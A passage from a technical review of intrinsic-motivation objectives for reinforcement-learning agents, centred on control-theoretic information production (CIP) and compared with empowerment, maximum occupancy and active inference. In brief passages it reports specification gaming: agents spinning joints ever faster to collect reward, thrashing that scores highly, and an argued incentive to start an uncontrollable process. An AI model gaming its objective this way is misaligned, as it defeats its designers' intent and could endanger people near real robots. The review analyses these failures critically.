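Whatever the controller does, a disturbance in $y$ triples at every step. The feedback can still shrink disturbances in $x$, so the closed-loop rate is $\ln3$. The open-loop rate is $\ln2+\ln3=\ln6$.

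| System | Open-loop rate | Closed-loop rate | January CIP | October CIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| $x$ and $y$ | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

The January score does not depend on $y$, because feedback does not affect $y$. The October score more than doubles, although the agent has gained no control.

In this system the extra 1.10 would not change what an agent does, because it is the same in every state. It would matter if the agent could choose whether the growth happens. Suppose a switch starts a chaotic mixer whose motion the agent can't correct once it is running. Pressing the switch adds nothing to the January score, but raises the October score by the sum of the mixer's positive exponents. An agent that maximises the October score therefore has a reason to start a process it can't control.

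The October definition requires control indirectly, but only in systems that leave the unstable state unless the agent holds them there. To collect a high rate for long, an agent has to stay where disturbances grow fast, and a pendulum with a dead motor soon falls from the top. The mixer needs no such control because it stays chaotic without any help. The definition also doesn't rule out wild movement, since *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* lists uncontrolled thrashing among the ways an agent can score highly.

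Restoring the second term might not remove the thrashing. The January formula subtracts only the growth that feedback fails to suppress, so a violent motion could still score highly if a good controller could have kept it on its path. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* instead proposes looking for versions of CIP that limit the agent's control power and speed. For now, "controllable" describes how CIP agents behave in favourable systems, but the October formula doesn't require controllability.

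### An entropy that includes the controls

Control theorists already have an entropy for systems with changing inputs. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) describes invariance entropy, which is defined for a set of states that the system must not leave. For each number of steps, there is a smallest number of control sequences needed so that every starting point in the set has at least one that keeps the system inside it. The entropy is the exponential rate at which this number grows with time.

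Suppose the state in the earlier example, $x_{t+1}=2x_t+u_t$, must stay between $-1$ and 1. Under a fixed sequence of controls, the gap between any two states doubles at each step, because the controls shift both equally. One sequence can therefore keep the state within the limits for $n$ steps only for starting points in an interval at most $2/2^n$ wide. The whole range is 2 wide, so covering it takes at least $2^n$ sequences. That many are also enough. The controller can stay within the limits by choosing $-1$ when the state is positive and $+1$ when it is negative, and two choices per step give at most $2^n$ sequences. The invariance entropy is $\ln 2$ per step, the same as both versions of CIP.

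When the unreachable variable $y$ is added and must also stay between $-1$ and 1, no collection of control sequences is large enough, because almost every starting value of $y$ leaves the range. The invariance entropy is therefore infinite, whereas the January score is 0.69 and the October score is 1.79.

Invariance entropy is the smallest data rate between sensor and controller that can keep the state inside a set of permitted states. Near an equilibrium, it matches the rate in the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) extends the idea to systems with uncertain disturbances and proves that the entropy is still a tight lower bound on the data rate. But someone has to choose the permitted states, and although a large invariance entropy means that the control task is demanding, the theory gives no reason to seek demanding tasks.

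### Derived or postulated?

Shah and Tiomkin write that CIP "emerges directly" from the theory of optimal control, unlike objectives that researchers "postulated from heuristic or biological inspiration". Anyone who accepts the quadratic cost and the linear approximation can derive the quantity from the theory by deleting the feedback term, which gives the open-loop rate, but the instruction to maximise CIP does not follow from the theory.

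Optimal control minimises cost, and instability raises that cost. With the state and control weights both set to 1, the Riccati solution is 1.13 for a system that halves disturbances at every step, 4.24 for one that doubles them and 9.11 for one that triples them. A controller that had to choose one of these systems to control, knowing that a disturbance would come, would minimise expected cost by choosing the first, whereas an agent that maximises CIP would choose the third. The derivation therefore does not support CIP's preference for less stable systems, and the most natural reading of the theory suggests the opposite preference.

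CIP also uses the open-loop rate for a different purpose. In the derivation, a goal and a cost determine the path, and the matrices $X$ and $Y$ describe how disturbances behave near it. A CIP agent has no goal, so it uses the rate to choose the path. This use of the rate is a new principle that needs its own justification.

The objective doesn't have to be the sum of the positive exponents. The determinant of $Y$ leads to that sum, but the trace, which adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix, would lead to the largest exponent alone. In the example with $x$ and $y$, the trace gives $\ln3$ instead of $\ln6$. Neither quantity depends on the goal. Nguyen and colleagues treated the two as separate rewards in 2024 and tested them against each other.

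Before this reward was derived from optimal control, Tiomkin and two co-authors had already rewarded a learning agent with the sum of positive Lyapunov exponents, cut off after a finite time. They hypothesised that this would help an agent learn to stabilise a system, drawing on earlier results that connected Lyapunov exponents with empowerment. The subtraction of the closed-loop rate was new in the January definition. When Shah and Tiomkin removed that term, they returned to nearly the same reward, but they could now derive it from optimal control.

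The maximum occupancy principle has a similar gap between its theorem and its aim, but its theorem leaves only entropy as a candidate. In optimal control, several quantities don't depend on the goal, including the feedback gain, the closed-loop rate and the value Hessian.

Shah and Tiomkin's reason for maximising CIP comes from their experiments. Their agents raised themselves and balanced upright, which matches earlier intuitions about how a motivated agent should behave. Shah and Tiomkin take this as support for the idea that physical intelligence lies at "the edge of controllable chaos". This is a legitimate way to argue for an objective, and Klyubin and colleagues argued for empowerment in the same way, as Wissner-Gross and Freer did for causal entropic forces.

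A better theoretical reason might come from the study of how much effort it takes to move a system to a new state. Suppose an agent starts at zero and wants to be one unit away after five steps. If the system halves disturbances at each step, the smallest possible sum of squared controls is 0.75. If it doubles them, the sum is 0.003, because the dynamics amplify an early push. An agent that expects to receive unknown goals could therefore do well to wait in an unstable state, as long as keeping its balance there doesn't take too much effort. This argument brings CIP close to empowerment, and it depends on $f_u$, the effect of the controls, which the October definition leaves out.

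## What do agents that maximise information production do?

In simulation, agents that maximise information production usually swing or push themselves upright and then keep their balance. Nguyen and colleagues observed this in 2024 with SuPLE, a reward based on the sum of positive Lyapunov exponents. They wanted a robot to learn to right itself from a natural resting position. In simulation, researchers often make this easier by starting practice runs in random states, some close to the goal. That is impractical with a real robot, because someone would have to place it in each of those states.

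### Learning to stand up from rest

Training with SuPLE repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts, and the program records the states it visits.
2. From each of these states, the program follows the system forward without control and tracks a set of tiny disturbances at right angles to each other. After every step it records how much each one has grown and makes them perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth.
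3. The program converts the growth into rates and adds up the positive ones. The total is the reward for that state.
4. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, updates the policy to collect more reward.

Nguyen and colleagues compared SuPLE with three other rewards: the largest exponent alone, a penalty for squared distance from the upright position, and a reward of 1 near that position and 0 elsewhere. They trained ten policies with each reward on each system, always starting from rest. All four rewards worked on the single pendulum. On the cart with a pole, the all-or-nothing reward failed in the detailed results, although the paper's summary counts it as a success. On the double pendulum, which has two links and moves chaotically, only SuPLE worked.

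All four rewards solved the double pendulum when training could start from random states, so SuPLE's advantage was in finding the way up. Its reward forms ridges that extend from the upright position far into the state space, so an agent can reach a ridge from far away and follow it to the top. Nobody yet has a theory of how far these ridges extend in a given system.

The derivation of CIP from optimal control could have led to either the largest exponent or the sum of exponents. The largest exponent's failure on the double pendulum is a practical reason to prefer the sum, though the evidence comes from only one system. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that neither reward can send an agent to a state that someone wants for reasons unrelated to instability.

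### Measuring growth without huge numbers

To score a plan, a CIP agent needs the growth rate of the matrix $Y$, which adds up the effects of an uncorrected disturbance. But $Y$ itself soon becomes too large to store. In the one-variable system that doubles disturbances at every step, it exceeds the largest number in standard double-precision arithmetic after 512 steps. Shah and Tiomkin therefore keep track of its inverse, which shrinks safely towards zero, and of $h_t=\ln\det Y_t$:

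$$h_t=h_{t+1}+\ln\det\left(Y_{t+1}^{-1}+f_xf_x^\top\right)$$

$$Y_t^{-1}=I-f_x^\top\left(Y_{t+1}^{-1}+f_xf_x^\top\right)^{-1}f_x$$

The calculation starts at the end of the plan, with $h_T=0$ and $Y_T^{-1}=I$, and works backwards. Dividing $h_0$ by $2T$ gives the estimated rate per step.

In the doubling system, $Y$ runs through 1, 5, 21 and 85. The program adds $\ln5$, then $\ln4.2$, then $\ln4.05$, with the increments approaching $\ln4$. Half of that is $\ln2$, the correct rate. If the system halved disturbances instead, the increments would be $\ln1.25$, then $\ln1.05$, approaching zero. Shrinking directions therefore add nothing to the long-run rate, and the program doesn't need to identify them, whereas the usual method calculates every exponent separately and then discards the negative ones.

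Shah and Tiomkin tested the estimator on the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model from weather research. For two standard settings, the known rates are 0.906 and 1.498 nats per second. The estimator converged to both faster than the usual method. They then tested it on Lorenz-96, a related model that can have any number of variables, at five sizes from 10 to 100. With 100 variables, the estimator gave 25.70 and the usual method gave 25.69. The two never differed by more than 0.01 at any size.

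These are good results for the arithmetic, and the estimator could be useful outside research on motivation. But the results concern long-run rates, whereas an agent uses the estimator to compare plans a few hundred steps long.

### Planning towards instability

Shah and Tiomkin's agent doesn't learn a policy. It has a simulator of its own body and works out what to do as it goes along:

1. Draw a batch of random action sequences. Successive actions resemble each other, so that pushes build up instead of cancelling out.
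2. Run each sequence in the simulator from the present state and record the Jacobian $f_x$ at every step.
3. Score each sequence with the estimator, and on some systems subtract a penalty for strong actions.
4. Keep the best 10% or 20% and centre the random distribution on them. On some systems, repeat from step 1 with the new distribution.
5. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, observe the new state and start again.

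The score is calculated as if disturbances go uncorrected, but the agent does correct them because it replans after every action. Once a pendulum is at the top, plans that keep it there score higher than plans that let it fall.

This planning takes a lot of computation. For the double pendulum, the planner tries 1,024 sequences of 512 steps up to ten times before each action, which is as many as 5.2 million simulated steps for one real step.

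In the January version of the paper, the score was still the difference between the open-loop and closed-loop rates. With this score, the agent swung up and balanced a single pendulum, a pole on a cart and a double pendulum. It could not turn the pole on the cart directly, so it moved the cart back and forth to build up the swing. On the double pendulum, it used strong actions near the bottom and fine ones near the top. The single pendulum's score began to rise before the pendulum was upright, because the score covers the planned future as well as the present. The double pendulum had the highest scores and the single pendulum had the lowest.

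The double pendulum settled at a slight angle instead of straight up. Shah and Tiomkin suggest that the agent prefers the states most sensitive to disturbance. This explanation is doubtful because a double pendulum held still by constant torques has the highest sum of positive growth rates when both links point straight up. The tilt may instead come from the limited horizon, the random search or the closed-loop term that the January score subtracted.

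### How high did they stand?

The October version adds a triple pendulum and a "gibbon", a flat humanoid figure that starts out hanging. It also compares CIP with other intrinsic objectives. The measure is the average height of the pendulum's tip or the gibbon's head over ten random seeds, on a scale from 0 (hanging) to 1 (fully upright).

| System | CIP | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
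| Double pendulum | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.993 | 0.343 |
| Planar humanoid | 0.932 | 0.399 |

A double pendulum that is straight but leans by 11 degrees would score 0.991, so these averages do not rule out a tilt like the one in January. Shah and Tiomkin also ran DIAYN, DADS and three methods based on curiosity or state entropy, and report that only CIP got the humanoid to right itself.

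Empowerment is the closest alternative, since it also favours states where small actions have large effects. Both agents could use the simulator's derivatives, but their planners differed. The empowerment baseline comes from *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, whose agent picks one action at a time and can get stuck at a local maximum of the score, while CIP's planner compares whole sequences hundreds of steps long. Shah and Tiomkin also ran empowerment deterministically, so its scores don't show how much its results would vary.

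The position of the motor may matter too. In the earlier paper, empowerment balanced a double pendulum whose motor was at the joint between the two links, whereas in Shah and Tiomkin's version the motor turns the base. The score of 0.543 is therefore evidence only that one empowerment controller failed on one arrangement. Comparing the objectives themselves would require using the same planner, horizon and motor for both.

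The other baselines were at a different disadvantage, because they learned from interaction, with default settings and without access to the simulator's derivatives. CIP had an accurate model of the system from the start and could try out its actions before taking them. The comparison favoured the skill-based methods in one respect, because Shah and Tiomkin scored only the best skill that each one found.

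The evaluators also chose height as their measure of usefulness. Shah and Tiomkin argue that self-righting is a precondition for efficient walking, and they acknowledge that diversity and curiosity objectives aim at something else. But CIP's signal peaks when these systems are upright, so measuring height favours CIP. If the measure were the number of different states visited, an agent that balances in one spot would do badly. The table is good evidence that the planner, starting from rest, can find the most unstable position of a fairly complicated body without being told where it is, but it is weaker evidence that CIP is the better motive.

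All four systems also have an unstable position for the agent to find. Pushing a ball around a flat, frictionless box would suit CIP less well. Away from the walls, a small change in the ball's position or speed has the same effect everywhere, so CIP gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another, and any preference must come from collisions. An agent that maximises empowerment would move away from the walls, as it does on the grid.

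### A version that learns

*Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, from the same laboratory, removes some of these doubts by training every agent with reinforcement learning. The planner's estimator works backwards from the end of a plan, so it can't give a learning agent a reward as it acts. The new method, Forward CIP, runs the calculation in the other direction. At each step the agent receives

$$r_t=\ln\det\left(S_t+f_x^\top f_x\right)$$

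where the matrix $S_t$ summarises how disturbances have grown so far. Over a long run, half the average reward gives the same growth rate as before. The reward depends on the past through $S_t$, so the agent also receives $S_t$ as an input, which makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. This avoids a weakness of SuPLE, where each reward already covers a stretch of the future, so that adding up rewards counts the same growth several times. As a check, the researchers trained a value function on the Lorenz system, and it recovered the known rate of 0.906.

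The baselines in the table are DIAYN; SMM, which spreads its visits over many states; APT, which rewards state entropy; and ICM, which rewards prediction error on features the agent can affect. Each score is the average height over the last tenth of an episode, across ten seeds.

| System | Forward CIP | DIAYN | SMM | APT | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
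| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Planar humanoid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

This comparison is fairer because all the agents learned in the same environments, with the same motors and starting states. CIP's lead therefore doesn't depend on having a planner. But only Forward CIP gets a reward computed from the simulator's derivatives, and $S_t$ gives its policy information that the others lack. A curious agent may also have reached the top earlier in training and moved on once its model could predict what happened there. A score for the final policy would miss this.

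The researchers had to change two of the environments to get these results. Without friction in the joints, the agent learned to collect reward by spinning them ever faster. Extra damping on the triple pendulum and the humanoid stopped this. The baselines trained with the same damping, but it was added to fix a fault in CIP. The researchers also started half of the humanoid's practice runs near the upright position. Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper shares a co-author with this one, had criticised this kind of help as impractical for real robots. The three pendulum systems always started from hanging, so their results are stronger evidence that the agent can get upright without such help.

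### From standing to running

*Bellman Meets Lyapunov* also uses CIP to help a simulated walker learn to move forward. A walker rewarded only for forward speed tends to scoot along the ground, so designers normally add a reward for holding the body upright. The paper instead trains the agent on Forward CIP alone, then gradually adds a reward for speed while keeping CIP in place. It evaluates the agent with the full hand-designed reward, which was not used in training.

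| Training | Walker: full reward | Walker: body height | Hopper: full reward | Hopper: body height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP, then CIP and speed | 0.60 | 1.19 m | 0.39 | 0.73 m |
| Speed only | 0.10 | 0.46 m | 0.00 | 0.33 m |
| Full hand-designed reward | 0.78 | 1.13 m | 0.52 | 0.79 m |

With CIP, the two-legged walker ran upright at 4.5 metres per second, about as fast as the agent that scooted. The one-legged hopper's score varied widely between runs because the hand-designed reward drops to zero when the body sinks below a fixed height. All ten hoppers hopped upright, some in a deep crouch, and on average travelled about 40% faster than the agent trained on the full reward.

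Agents that first trained on the four other intrinsic objectives all ended up scooting. However, they stopped pursuing those objectives when the reward for speed began, as is usual for these methods, while the CIP agent kept pursuing CIP throughout. The experiment therefore shows that CIP can replace a reward for posture on these two bodies, but not how much of the difference comes from CIP itself rather than from keeping an intrinsic reward switched on.

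### The same quantity with the opposite sign

Tiomkin co-authored all three studies in which agents maximise growth rates, and no independent group appears to have repeated them. Other researchers have instead sought to reduce Lyapunov exponents.

In *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward*, Andrejev (2026) trained an agent to keep a pendulum upright by moving its pivot up and down. Physicists have long known that a fast enough vibration makes the upright position stable. The reward was the negative of the largest Lyapunov exponent over a quarter of a second, minus a penalty for moving the pivot more than about 10 centimetres. The agent discovered the vibration and learned to damp the pendulum's swing. The pendulum settled a quarter of a degree from vertical and then moved by only a hundredth of a degree. When the reward penalised the squared angle instead, the pendulum stayed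 up but wandered much more.

Andrejev calculated the exponent with the pivot's motion held fixed, so it is an open-loop rate. A frictionless pendulum has two exponents that add up to zero, so when the largest is positive, it is also the sum of the positive exponents. Andrejev's agent therefore minimised the quantity that a CIP agent maximises, and it too kept its pendulum upright. The tasks differed because Andrejev's pendulum started within 6 degrees of vertical and the agent could make the upright position stable. Even so, the result shows that we can't tell from good balance alone whether an agent was seeking instability or avoiding it.

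*GIFT* (2026) takes a policy that has already learned a task and trains it further with a reward that penalises divergence between its observations. This cut the largest exponent about tenfold without harming task performance. That exponent describes the system with its policy in control, and a CIP agent that balances well also has a low closed-loop rate, so the result does not conflict with CIP.

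### Beyond the simulator

All experiments with CIP so far have been in simulation, where the program can get exact derivatives. A physical robot would have to learn them from data or use a policy trained in simulation. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* suggests taking the derivatives from a learned model of the world, like the ones that curious agents train, but doesn't test this.

Scaling is another obstacle. Shah and Tiomkin found in January that their planner did not scale well to bodies with many variables or to long horizons. The learning version avoids the planner but must store the matrix $S_t$, which has $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries for $n$ state variables. For a robot with 100 variables, that is 5,050 numbers in each of the thousands of simulated copies trained in parallel.

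Shah and Tiomkin also warn that agents with intrinsic motives may behave unpredictably because nobody has told them what to do, and that this could endanger people if the agents control real robots without oversight. Their laboratory has already seen mildly unpredictable behaviour in simulation, where the agents spun their joints and the hopper thrashed about until the researchers added damping to the joints. On a real robot, such movements could injure someone nearby before anyone could add damping.

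## Do entropy and production objectives escape the designer's choices?

CIP removes the choice that Shah and Tiomkin object to. The agent computes its score from the derivatives of a system's motion along a path, so the designer doesn't have to name one variable as the source of information and another as the target. CIP also doesn't need two of empowerment's settings, the sensor noise and the power budget for actions. Those settings could reverse an empowerment agent's preference between states A and B. State A doubles the effect of a push in two directions, while state B triples it in one direction and leaves it unchanged in the other. If disturbances grow by these factors at every step, A scores $\ln4$ and B scores $\ln3$, whatever sensor the agent has.

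The weights on errors also drop out, but only for an infinitely long plan, and real agents have to plan over a limited number of steps.

### Weights in a finite plan

Shah and Tiomkin's proof also limits how much the weights can matter in a finite plan. If all of them lie between two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the plan covers $T$ steps of a system with $n$ state variables, the choice of weights can change the estimated growth rate by up to

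$$\frac{n\,\ln(b/a)}{2T}$$

nats per step. The double pendulum has four state variables, two angles and two speeds, and its planner looked 512 steps ahead. If the largest weight is 100 times the smallest, the estimate can vary by 0.018 nats per step. For the triple pendulum, with six variables and 128 steps, the figure is 0.108.

How much this matters depends on the length of a step. If each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and each pendulum has one-metre links with equal weights at their ends, the two figures are 1.8 nats per second for the double pendulum and 10.8 for the triple. Their true growth rates when held upright would be 8.2 and 14.6 nats per second. The possible variation would therefore be about a fifth of the true rate for the double pendulum and about three quarters for the triple.

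These are worst cases, and a change in the scores doesn't always change what the agent does. Multiplying every weight by 100 adds the same amount to the score of every plan, so the agent still picks the same one. On a frictionless single pendulum, even weighting speed more than angle shifts the scores for hanging and balancing almost equally over a long plan. The weights can change the agent's choice when disturbances end up in a heavily weighted variable under one plan and a lightly weighted one under another.

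Shah and Tiomkin set every weight in their estimator to 1 "without loss of generality", so in a finite plan a disturbance of one radian counts as much as a disturbance of one radian per second. Storing speeds in degrees per second instead would change the ranking of plans as if speeds had about 3,300 times the weight. In the January version of the paper, they called CIP "representation-independent", which is true only in the infinite limit.

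### Patience and effort

Shah and Tiomkin also set a horizon and a penalty on effort for each system:

| System | Horizon (steps) | Penalty on effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 400 | 0 |
| Double pendulum | 512 | 0 |
| Triple pendulum | 128 | 2.5 |
| Planar humanoid | 512 | 9.0 |

The horizon affects the accuracy of the estimate and also determines how long the agent will wait for a higher rate. Suppose the agent can immediately reach an unstable position where disturbances grow by 0.02 nats per step. At another position, 100 steps away, they grow by 0.05 nats per step, but there is no growth on the way. Over 128 steps, going to the distant position averages 0.011 nats per step, so the agent takes the near one. Over 512 steps, the distant position averages 0.040, so the agent goes there. The preference changes at 167 steps. With an infinite horizon, the agent would always choose the position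 with the higher rate, however far away it was.

The penalty is a different kind of choice because it is an external reward in the ordinary sense, a fixed score for actions that someone set in advance. The planner multiplies the penalty by the average squared strength of a plan's actions and subtracts the result from the plan's score. With a penalty of 9, a plan with an average squared strength of 0.1 loses 0.9. Shah and Tiomkin accurately describe CIP as the humanoid's "sole intrinsic motivation signal", but the penalty gave the humanoid an extrinsic signal as well.

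The effort penalty contains no information about which position to reach, and effort uses up some resource in every real body. But the designer still has to decide how much instability is worth a given amount of effort, and this tradeoff differed between the triple pendulum and the humanoid.

### The system and its limits

CIP needs a list of state variables, so the designer has to decide what counts as part of the system. For example, a robot arm might sit next to a small double pendulum, which moves chaotically once pushed. The arm can raise its score by pushing the pendulum if the list includes it, but has no reason to touch it if the list covers only the arm's joints. Similarly, an empowerment agent approached the pushable box only when its sensor reported the box's position.

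The body can partly settle this question, since a robot that measures only its own joints has a natural list of variables. But an empowerment agent can also take its variables from its body, by using all its motors and sensors. CIP's main advantage over that form of empowerment is that it doesn't need noise and power settings.

The CIP formula does not include the controls, but limits on the actions still matter because they determine which paths the agent can follow. For example, suppose an agent balances a one-metre pole on a cart by setting the cart's acceleration directly. When the cart stands still and the pole is upright, disturbances grow at 3.13 nats per second. If the cart accelerates steadily at 20 metres per second squared, the pole can balance while leaning 64 degrees forward, and disturbances grow at 4.72 nats per second. On an endless track, the agent would therefore achieve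 higher CIP by accelerating forever than by balancing on the spot. A short track or a weak motor prevents this, so the calm balancing in the experiments depends partly on limits that a designer set.

The motion also has to be smooth enough to have derivatives. The panel of buttons and lamps from the earlier example has none, so CIP can't rank the two rooms. Walking robots raise a similar problem, because a foot's speed changes abruptly when it hits the floor. If a simulator treats the floor as a stiff spring, the derivative during the impact depends on the stiffness the programmer chose.

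If a physical robot learned its derivatives from data, someone would have to choose the model's size and training data. Shah and Tiomkin criticise curiosity methods because their behaviour depends on network capacity. A CIP agent with a learned model could have the same weakness, since a network that smooths over a sharp change in the dynamics would underestimate the instability there.

### Maximum occupancy: what counts as an action, and as death

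The maximum occupancy principle doesn't need a source or a target either. Its formula has two entropy weights, $\alpha$ for actions and $\beta$ for the world's response, but only their ratio affects behaviour. Doubling both weights doubles the value of every state and leaves the best policy unchanged. When $\beta=0$, $\alpha$ has no effect on behaviour.

The ratio between the weights on the two kinds of entropy can affect where the agent spends its time. In a variant of the cart-pole experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made pushes sometimes fail on the right half of the track. With $\beta=0$, the agent spent less time on the right as failures became more common. It spent more time there when $\beta$ was raised, and with $\beta=1$ its time there was greatest at an intermediate failure rate. The argument for using entropy assumes that a path's score depends only on its probability, which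 gives both kinds of entropy equal weight, so choosing any other ratio is a separate decision.

Terminal states have a larger effect. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call them the "only externally imposed conditions" in their experiment with the four-legged robot, which died when its torso touched the ground or rose above a maximum height. In the cart experiment, an agent died when its pole tilted past 36 degrees. The designers chose this limit, which doesn't mark any physical change in a real pole. They made it wider than usual so that the agents could reach more states, and this gave the agents more room to swing the pole.

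An animal's body determines its terminal states. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* gives dehydration and devastating fractures as examples, and treats such limits as boundary conditions on behaviour rather than as motives. It also acknowledges that entropy alone would favour jerky limb movements that wear out joints and ligaments, and suggests that pain and fatigue may have evolved as warnings. This is a good reply where the body is fragile, but in a simulator joints wear out only if a programmer makes them.

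With continuous actions, whether the agent prefers life to death can even depend on the units used for its actions. Suppose a robot has eight motors, and its policy can set each one to any value between $-1$ and 1. Choosing evenly over that range gives an entropy of $8\ln2$, or 5.5 nats per step, so staying alive is worth more than death, which counts as zero. If the programmer writes the same commands in a unit ten times larger, they run from $-0.1$ to 0.1, and the most random policy has an entropy of $8\ln0.2$, or $-12.9$ nats per step. Every step of life then lowers the total, so an agent that counts death as zero should seek it. The designer can fix this by choosing a suitable unit or a different value for death, but either choice sets how much the agent values being alive.

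### Active inference: where preferences come from

In active inference, the utility is easier to find because the agent has a distribution over the observations it prefers. Kiefer regards this as a kind of intrinsic motivation, since the preferences are built into the agent and not learned, but he acknowledges that in computer models they work much like an ad hoc reward function.

But Kiefer points out that the theory doesn't need a separate list of preferences. In one formulation, the agent uses a single model both to predict the world and to define what it prefers. It averages over its possible actions to find which observations are typical for it, then acts to keep getting them. The designer doesn't have to write down a preferred temperature, for example, but still has to supply either the model or the experience from which the agent learns the model. If an agent learned what is typical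 in a bad situation, it would try to stay in that situation.

The designer could also leave out the preferences. Kiefer notes that minimising expected free energy then amounts to maximising the information observations give about hidden states. This removes the utility but makes the objective one of information transmission, with states as the source and observations as the target.

### The choices side by side

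The table lists what each objective needs besides a body and a way to compute the result. Its empowerment entry follows *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, which measures the information between past actions and future states.

| Objective | Utility | Variables | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reward | Score for states or actions | None beyond those in the score | Discount |
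| Empowerment | None | Actions and future states (or sensor readings) | Horizon, noise, power budget |
| Prediction error and learning progress | None | Features to predict | Type and size of model |
| Information gain | None | Model parameters and next state | Prior beliefs, type of model, horizon |
| Skill discovery | None | Skill label and states (or chosen features) | Number of labels, network size |
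| Predictive information | None | Present and next sensor readings | Time between readings |
| Causal entropic forces | None | State variables that make up a path | Horizon, strength of the force, reference motion |
| Maximum occupancy | Value of death relative to life | Actions and states to count | Ratio of weights, discount, terminal states |
| Active inference | Preferred observations | Hidden states and observations | Horizon, strictness in following the best policy |
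| CIP | Penalty on effort in two of four systems | State variables, with no source or target | Horizon, units, action limits |

Every row involves choices, but some choices reveal much more than others about what the designer wants. Showing a skill-discovery agent only its $x$ and $y$ position reveals that the designer wants it to travel, whereas a horizon of 512 steps doesn't suggest that a humanoid should stand up. CIP does well by this standard on the pendulums, because someone who didn't know what the agent should do could still write down the state variables.

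The table also leaves out the designer's choice of principle. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that a good general objective is to minimise the entropy of the states an agent visits, whereas a maximum occupancy agent tries to make its future more varied. Both objectives are meant to apply to any agent without a task, but an engineer who picks one is still choosing whether the agent should stabilise its surroundings or keep moving.

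### Is an intrinsic objective just another utility?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues count a reward as intrinsic only if it depends explicitly on the agent's policy. The surprise of an action meets this condition, but a fixed score for each state and action does not.

Empowerment seems to fail too, since its value in each state doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Moreno-Bote and colleagues count it as intrinsic because it uses the entropy of action sequences, but those sequences are imagined, and the calculation sets their probabilities. Their argument works better for the additive approximation to empowerment with a negative $\beta$, which does contain the agent's policy.

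Maximum occupancy also partly fails the test. The reward term weighted by $\alpha$ depends on the policy, but the term weighted by $\beta$ is the entropy of the world's response to an action, which is the same for every policy. One of the objective's two terms would therefore count as extrinsic. CIP's open-loop rate also fails, because it depends on the path and the dynamics but not on how likely the agent was to choose that path.

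In 2024, Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues had used a wider definition, under which a reward was intrinsic if it depended on the policy or on the transition probabilities, since either can change as the agent learns. Empowerment, CIP and both parts of maximum occupancy meet this definition. But both it and the narrower one are too broad. Suppose an engineer gives a dishwashing robot one point per clean dish, multiplied by the surprise of the action that cleaned it. This reward depends on the policy, so it counts as intrinsic under both definitions, although it obviously specifies a task.

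A sceptic can object without relying on either definition. For an agent that follows two-step empowerment on the square floor with walls, someone could calculate the value of every cell, from 2.58 bits in the corner to 3.70 bits in the open, and give these values to an ordinary agent as rewards for entering each cell. If the second agent also looks only one step ahead, it will make the same moves as the first, so an observer couldn't tell which one had the intrinsic motive.

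One answer is that the two agents behave differently when the body changes. Suppose both lose the ability to move left. In open space they can now reach 9 cells in two steps, instead of 13. They can also reach 9 from the left wall, away from the corners, so the wall no longer reduces their options. An agent that recalculates its empowerment therefore has no reason to leave the wall. The agent with the old list still moves two cells to the right and can never come back. Each list is a utility for one body in one place, and the formula produces a new one when the body changes.

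Nguyen and colleagues make a similar case for Lyapunov exponents, which they call a "system-immanent" reward because it comes from the system's own dynamics. A designer who uses the sum of positive exponents has to know the equations of motion, which a simulator already contains, but doesn't have to know beforehand that the goal is, for example, to be upright. The designer can also use the same formula on a different robot.

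This is the best reason to treat intrinsic objectives as a separate category, but the difference is one of degree. Some external rewards also transfer easily. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their comparison agents one point for each step alive, and the same reward worked for a mouse, a cart and a four-legged robot. Intrinsic formulas often need new settings when the body changes. CIP's effort penalty, for example, was 0 for the double pendulum and 9 for the humanoid.

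A second answer is that maximum occupancy produces behaviour that no fixed list of rewards can reproduce through ordinary reward maximisation. In the two-state world, the best policy was to stay at A with a probability of 0.618. An agent with fixed rewards either finds one action better and always takes it, or finds both equally good and has no reason to prefer 0.618 to any other probability. Moreno-Bote and colleagues similarly argue that an infinite penalty for dying would push an agent along a fixed course as far from danger as possible, whereas a maximum occupancy agent keeps using all the safe paths.

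So maximum occupancy, at least through its action entropy, is not a utility in the usual sense of a fixed score for states and actions. Empowerment and CIP become such utilities once someone has fixed the body, the dynamics and the settings. All three are utilities in the looser sense that each gives the agent a number to maximise, but that sense covers anything an agent could pursue.

How the settings were chosen matters more for a designer. If a researcher adjusts the horizon and the penalty until a simulated humanoid stands up, that goal has shaped the objective, even though the formula contains no reward for standing.
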